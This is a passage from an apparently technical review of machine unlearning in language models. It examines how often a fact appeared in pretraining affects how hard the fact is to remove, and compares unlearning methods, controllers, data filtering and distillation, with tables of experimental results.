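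This is one reason a larger model might decline more slowly in the formula above, with a smaller $\delta$. It also means that more text alone may not teach a small model a rare fact, because the features that lose the competition lose it at any token count. A newer, larger model will probably know many facts that its predecessors missed, which could include personal details that a developer has to remove. But the new model would hold these facts most weakly, so they should be among the easiest to remove if repetition does make facts harder to unlearn. The average difficulty of unlearning across everything the model knows could therefore rise or fall between generations, even if every fact that the old model knew became harder to unlearn.

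Huang and colleagues studied tasks with a rule to discover, and a phone number has no such rule. They note that they didn't check larger or overtrained language models.

### Does longer training make a model easier to change?

Extra training may also make a model more fragile. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

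They then trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They changed each model by the same amount, either by adding random noise to its parameters or by fine-tuning it at a fixed learning rate. These changes worsened predictions on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. They did not see an overall loss from longer pretraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the amount of pretraining at which the loss appears may depend on model size.

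Unlearning also changes a model's parameters after pretraining. If it behaves like these changes, a given update should do more damage in a model trained for longer, both to the unwanted facts and to the knowledge the developer wants to keep. It would then be easier to make the newer model forget, but harder to make it forget only the unwanted facts. Krishnan and colleagues' argument implies that common facts will resist unlearning, whereas fragility implies more collateral damage, so a study of successive model generations would need to measure both.

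Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, report that unlearning worked better after longer training. They studied grokking, in which a network first fits only its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly does better on new ones too. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and applied the same unlearning methods to versions saved before and after grokking. In one test, they used gradient ascent to make a ResNet, a common type of image network, forget 15% of the pictures in two classes. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures was then 71% for the grokked version and 76% for the earlier one, while accuracy on the retained pictures was 81% for the grokked version and 75% for the earlier one.

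The grokked network had better final scores, but it started at 100% on both sets, while the earlier version started at 79% on retained pictures and 86% on the pictures to forget. The grokked network lost 29 points on the forgotten pictures and 19 on the retained ones, and the earlier version lost 11 and 4. Judged by the ratio of these losses, the earlier version forgot more selectively. Accuracy on unseen pictures supports Liang and Li, because the grokked network lost almost none of it and the earlier version lost 4 points. They also found that updates for forgotten and retained pictures pointed in nearly the same direction before grokking, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, which fell to 0.426 afterwards.

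In their results, longer training made unlearning harder until grokking occurred and easier afterward. A language model trained on trillions of tokens might be before or after that point, or might never reach it for most of its knowledge.

The experiment on a language model doesn't settle this. Liang and Li fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU for 100 epochs, found no model-wide grokking, and instead compared two kinds of examples within the model. Between epoch 20 and the end of training, the loss fell by less than 0.01 on the examples they call locally grokked and by more than 0.5 on the others. The table gives their scores for how easily text can be extracted from the model after it unlearned 100 examples of one kind or the other.

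| Method | Forget set: learned early | Forget set: learned late | Retain set: early examples removed | Retain set: late examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.366 | 0.563 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Gradient difference | 0.291 | 0.497 | 0.542 | 0.445 |
| NPO | 0.290 | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.508 |
| RMU | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

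Except with RMU, examples that the model learned early were easier to remove, and removing them did less damage. But every example went through the same 100 epochs, so this compares examples learned quickly with examples learned slowly, not more training with less. It is also puzzling that two different sets of examples have the same starting score, 0.630. If that is an average for the whole model, the early examples may have started higher or lower than the late ones, and the size of each drop is unknown.

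Another reason the result may not carry over to pretraining is that, as *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* argues, invented facts from fine-tuning tend to be isolated, while facts from pretraining are more entangled with the model's other knowledge. Pretraining also usually makes far fewer passes over the text than the 100 epochs here, so a model rarely fits all of it the way a model does before grokking. A common fact might still end up with a more orderly representation after appearing many times in different contexts, and Wu and colleagues' slight gain from rewording every fact is consistent with that. No one has shown this for facts learned in pretraining.

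### No direct test

No experiment appears to have tested one unlearning method on the same pretrained facts in successive generations of models, or in checkpoints of one model saved at different token counts. The claim that newer models are harder to unlearn from because they were trained on more text is therefore inferred from experiments on other questions.

*Unlearning What Matters* comes closest to comparing model generations, with tests on Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B. Before unlearning, the models scored 0.58, 0.81 and 0.90 on the authors to be forgotten, so the newest model had memorised them best. But these were again TOFU's invented authors, who appeared in all three models' fine-tuning data and not in their pretraining data. The models also differ in size, design and training text, so a difference between them couldn't be attributed to token count.

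The Hubble models would allow a cleaner test, because the same inserted texts occur in corpora of two sizes and matching models never saw those texts. Wei and colleagues ran three unlearning methods, including RMU, but only on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They tried to remove half of the texts inserted 256 times and keep the other half. None of the methods reached the desired result, and all of them weakened the model's memorization of the texts it was supposed to keep. Running the same methods on the model trained on 100 billion tokens would show whether corpus size matters when the number of copies is fixed. Comparing texts with 4 copies in the smaller corpus to texts with 16 in the larger one would come close to holding the number of copies per token fixed.

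Researchers could test this on real facts by unlearning the same capitals from versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining and checking whether the later ones are harder to unlearn from. *Revisiting the Past* uses versions saved after about 500, 2,207, 3,691 and 3,859 billion tokens as aids to unlearning facts added later by fine-tuning. The token count grows by a factor of 7.7 from the first to the last, close to the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Researchers would have to allow for the learning rate, which falls during pretraining, so an early version differs from a finished model in more than the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues met this problem with OLMo-1B and avoided it in their small models by training each one to the end of its own learning-rate schedule.

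The versions would also start with different knowledge, so equal drops in score wouldn't mean equal forgetting. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* handles this by setting a threshold for successful forgetting and comparing how much each model loses of the knowledge it was meant to keep. If later OLMo versions lost more of that knowledge to get the same capitals below the same threshold, that would be the first direct evidence that training on more text makes a model harder to unlearn from.

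## Can unlearning be adjusted to how common a fact is?

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that developers need unlearning methods that account for the data being removed. AdaPop, a method from August 2026, reportedly does this by adjusting how strongly it unlearns each fact based on the fact's popularity, with a controller to balance forgetting against retention. According to a machine-written summary, it leaked five times less under paraphrased questions and 1.6 times less under adversarial ones.

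A rule that adjusts unlearning to how common a fact is must apply stronger unlearning to either common or rare facts, and existing experiments give conflicting results about which.

### Separate learning rates

In one set of runs on the DUET benchmark, Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters on the questions, then unlearned city facts with LoRA at several learning rates. Before unlearning, the ROUGE-L score was 0.998 for popular facts and 0.994 for rare ones. The table gives the scores after unlearning, where lower means more forgetting.

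| Method | Popular, rate 0.00002 | Popular, rate 0.00004 | Rare, rate 0.00002 | Rare, rate 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.991 | 0.369 |
| GD | 0.821 | 0.044 | 0.993 | 0.942 |
| NPO | 0.997 | 0.214 | 0.987 | 0.312 |

With gradient ascent, the rare facts needed twice the learning rate to fall about as far as the popular ones, so a rule that unlearned popular facts more aggressively would have widened the gap. The same rule would have helped in the fine-tuned Gemma, where gradient difference and NPO removed most of the rare facts and barely affected the popular ones. A difference in popularity can therefore be a sign that two groups may need different settings, but it doesn't show which group needs the stronger one. To find out, a developer would have to unlearn a small sample of each group at several learning rates and measure the damage to retained knowledge. The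 researchers don't list that damage for the runs in the table.

Adjusting unlearning to a fact's popularity may be more workable with UNDIAL, the self-distillation method. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00005 lowered the fine-tuned Llama's score on popular facts only from 0.931 to 0.823, while the retain score rose from 0.990 to 1.000. A still higher rate might have removed more of the popular facts while barely lowering the retain score. Nobody tried it, and with the other three methods, rates above 0.00005 consistently caused catastrophic forgetting.

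Splitting the forget set also weakens each run. When Borisiuk and colleagues unlearned 1% of the facts instead of 5%, scores fell more slowly and the model usually needed a higher learning rate or more epochs. At 10%, the model forgot faster and lost retained knowledge earlier. A developer who divides one request into a common half and a rare half therefore can't simply reuse settings tuned on the whole request. The second run also starts from a model that the first has changed.

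Using separate rates for common and rare facts only requires sorting facts roughly into those two groups, which page views can do, but a continuous popularity weight would be mostly noise for rare facts.

### Using the model's own confidence

A developer could measure how firmly the model holds each fact instead of relying on the fact's popularity. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a difficulty score for individual samples, based on how much the model's response to a sample changes when the model is slightly disturbed. A small change indicates that the sample is in the model's "long-term memory" and is harder to unlearn. The score requires no training text or page views, so it would work for facts about a private person as well as for facts about a capital city.

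The answer's probability $p$ could serve the same purpose. In the two-answer toy model, dividing each fact's loss gradient by $1-p$ makes every margin fall at the same speed. A fact that starts at $p = 0.999$ then takes about three times as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.9, instead of a hundred times as long. If the developer also stops updating each fact when it reaches 0.5, the weaker fact isn't suppressed further while the stronger one is still falling.

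Such weights have drawbacks in a real network. At $p = 0.999$ the weight is 1,000, so a few near-certain facts would dominate each batch unless the developer capped the weights. A model can also be certain of its answer to one wording of a question but unsure of its answer to another, so a weight based on the first would be wrong for the second. Confidence doesn't measure how many retained facts share the same answer, which may matter more for collateral damage.

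### Controllers that decide when to push

A controller changes the balance between forgetting and retention during the run, while gradient difference and NPO with a retain loss keep it fixed. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes one in detail. This controller doesn't use a fact's popularity, but it shows what a controller can and can't do for common facts.

BLADE freezes the original parameters and trains LoRA adapters. Each round begins with several steps of ordinary training on the retain set, to repair damage from the round before. The method then computes a forget loss over the $N$ tokens of the forget text:

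$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\bigr).$$

Here $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$, which is high when the model is unsure of the next token, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The fraction $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how unsure the model must be before the loss stops acting on a token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\tau = 0.5$, for example, this happens once the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among about 360 equally likely tokens.

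The next step measures the retain loss on a fresh batch and subtracts a budget $\varepsilon$, which leaves the violation $r$. The adapters then take one step on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{outer}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \lambda r + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl[\max(0, r)\bigr]^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty and $\lambda$ is the controller's protection of the retain set. The round ends with an update to $\lambda$. If the retain loss went over budget, $\lambda$ grows by $\rho$ times the size of the violation. If it stayed within budget, $\lambda$ shrinks by $\rho$ times the unused amount, multiplied by a further constant $\alpha$.

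Because $\alpha$ is much smaller than 1, protection rises much faster than it falls. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and the retain loss were 0.2 over budget for one round, it would take 20 rounds at 0.1 under budget to undo the increase in protection.

The per-token stopping rule helps with a mixed forget set because weakly held facts drop out of the loss while strongly held ones stay in, but it doesn't remove the slow start. In the two-answer model, the force of an entropy loss on the margin $m$ is $p(1-p)\,m$, which is 0.198 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.007 at $p = 0.999$. At $p = 0.999$, this is about seven times the force of gradient ascent, but still 29 times weaker than the entropy loss's force at $p = 0.9$.

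A single $\lambda$ could also let common facts interfere with unlearning rare ones. If unlearning France's capital damages retained knowledge, the controller raises its protection for every fact, and the rare ones then get less forgetting pressure for many rounds. Separate controllers for common and rare facts would avoid this, but would mean the smaller, weaker runs described above.

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) deals more directly with the slow start. Its forget loss uses the gaps between logits and skips the softmax, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the model is nearly certain. Its controller also treats retention as a constraint. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared this method, which they call PDU, with their own, BLADE. On the TOFU benchmark with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and general ability was at least 0.800 for all three sizes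 of forget set, while PDU's ranged from 0.690 to 0.797. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PDU was narrowly ahead when the model had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. On the Harry Potter books, PDU scored only 0.372 on retained knowledge and BLADE scored 0.638, which the researchers attribute to PDU's unbounded loss. Common facts may need a strong forgetting gradient even when the model is nearly certain of them, but the loss has to be limited.

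*SAUL* (2026) instead puts the constraint on forgetting. The developer sets a threshold for sufficient forgetting, and while the model stays past it, the controller reduces the unlearning pressure, eventually to zero. If the threshold applies to an average over the whole forget set, the model could meet it by forgetting rare facts while common ones survive, as happened with Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's memorised passages. A separate threshold for each popularity group would prevent this.

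SAUL also keeps separate optimiser states for the forget and retain updates. Adam would then rescale a tiny forget gradient by the history of forget gradients alone, so the retain gradient couldn't outweigh it as easily. That should help when every fact in the forget set is near-certain, but it wouldn't help a near-certain fact that shares a batch with weaker ones.

No published study compares how any of these three methods performs on common and rare facts, so their advantage for common facts is inferred from how they work. TOFU can't be used for this comparison because its invented authors all appear equally often.

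### Several wordings in the forget set

In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, rewording the forget questions stopped unlearned names from returning and reduced the damage to the retain set. This method doesn't require knowing how often a fact appeared in pretraining. But a common fact probably needs more wordings than a rare one, because the pretraining text stated it in more ways. A developer could search the training text of an open model such as OLMo for these wordings, but would have to guess them for a closed model, probably by asking another language model for paraphrases. Each extra wording also adds updates, which makes the unlearning of that fact stronger as well as broader.

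The retain set needs as much care as the forget set, according to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026). It introduces SUITE, a set of training and test data that marks the boundary between the facts to be forgotten and related facts. Existing methods improved substantially when trained on it. The four topics to forget were the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. These are the results for a Llama model on the Jobs questions, in percent.

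| Method | Score on forget questions | Gibberish answers | Score on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.0 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| GD | 20.0 | 13.6 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 2.2 | 60.3 |
| PDU | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| JensUn | 4.0 | 86.8 | 60.9 |
| JensUn++ | 4.0 | 0.0 | 62.8 |

JensUn++, the paper's own method, cut the forget score to 4% of its original value without lowering the retain score. Jobs is one of the most written-about people in the technology industry, so fame alone didn't make this topic hard to suppress. The result doesn't show that the facts are gone from the parameters, and all four topics are famous, so there is no comparison with obscure ones. The forget score can also be misleading, since JensUn matched the best one even though most of its answers were gibberish.

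### A fine-tuning step first

In DUET, fine-tuning Llama on the forget facts before unlearning helped it keep its other knowledge when those facts were rare, but not when they were popular. Gemma kept more of its other knowledge in both cases, but after gradient difference and NPO it also kept nearly all the popular facts it was meant to forget. Fine-tuning first did little to help UNDIAL remove popular facts from Llama. In the pretrained model, the score on those facts barely changed, going from 0.766 to between 0.753 and 0.780 at the three learning rates tested. After fine-tuning, the score fell further, from 0.935 to 0.823 at the lowest, but the model still answered most of the questions.

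The result also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model before unlearning. When Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on questions from several domains, unlearning at a learning rate of 0.00002 reduced the forget scores to between 0 and 0.144 for every method and both kinds of fact. They report that the output collapsed almost completely, whereas models fine-tuned with LoRA remained stable.

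For this fine-tuning step, the developer does not need to know how often a fact appeared in pretraining, but does need the facts written as questions and answers. If the model has barely learned a phone number, fine-tuning could create most of the knowledge that unlearning then removes.

### How many missed copies are too many?

Developers can also filter the unwanted documents out before pretraining. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document and retrained their model, it did much worse on common facts, but the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats in several stages and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected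 by methods applied after pretraining, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated ability. The models could still use the dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt.

That filter targeted a specialised subject, but even a very good filter misses many copies of a common fact. If a fact has $n$ copies and the filter catches a share $c$ of them, the model still trains on $n(1-c)$ copies. The table applies this formula to the counts for OLMo's training text.

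| Fact | Copies in Dolma | Left after catching 99% | Left after catching 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Beijing | 28 million | 280,000 | 28,000 |
| Median common capital | 1,749,344 | 17,493 | 1,749 |
| Median rare capital | 4,897 | 49 | 5 |
| Median rare ZSRE fact | 226 | 2 | 0.2 |

If a filter removed 99% of the copies of each fact, the median common capital would still have more than three times as many copies as the median rare capital had before filtering. There is no fixed number of copies at which a model learns a fact. The largest BLOOM model answered a quarter of quiz questions correctly with about 10 relevant documents each, and in the Hubble models a biography left a clear trace at 16 copies but almost none at one. If a developer could tolerate at most 10 copies, the filter could miss about one copy in 23 of the median rare ZSRE fact, but only one in 175,000 of the median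 common capital.

These figures are rough, because a co-occurrence isn't always a statement of the fact and a filter will tend to miss unusual spellings, passing mentions and other languages. The copies it misses would then vary more in wording than the original text did, and varied wording helps a model learn a fact it can use. But Hubble's results suggest that a fixed number of missed copies matters less as the corpus grows.

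Filtering and unlearning could complement each other. A filter that removes 99.9% of copies would leave the median common capital with about a third as many copies as the median rare capital has without filtering, and Krishnan and colleagues found the rare capitals easier to unlearn. An experiment is needed to test whether the two together work better than either alone, ideally one that deliberately leaves in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the same facts.

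### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

A few steps of fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. To address this, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a randomly initialised student model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned teacher model. The student learned the teacher's behaviour but not the abilities still hidden in the teacher. UNDIAL instead starts from the existing model's parameters.

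With a fresh student, the fact's original exposure count can matter only through what the teacher still reveals, and the teacher may still reveal a lot about a common fact. If unlearning stops the teacher from answering direct questions but not from completing biographies, as in Krishnan and colleagues' small models, the student will learn the fact from the biographies. A common fact also comes up more often in whatever text the student trains on. Suppose the developer trains the student on text written by the teacher, the teacher reaches a million points where "Beijing" would be the right word, and it still produces the word 1% of the time. The student would see the fact 10,000 times, about twice as often as the median rare capital appears in Dolma. It would usually see something else at those points, so it might seldom answer "Beijing", but it would have had plenty of chances to learn the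 connection.

Lee and colleagues also propose UNDO, a version that needs less computation and starts the student as a noisy copy of the unlearned model. More noise makes the result more robust but requires more computation. At its strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. How often a fact appeared in pretraining could matter again here, because a fact stored in several places might survive partial noise better than a fact stored in one. A common fact might therefore need a noisier start and a longer distillation run.
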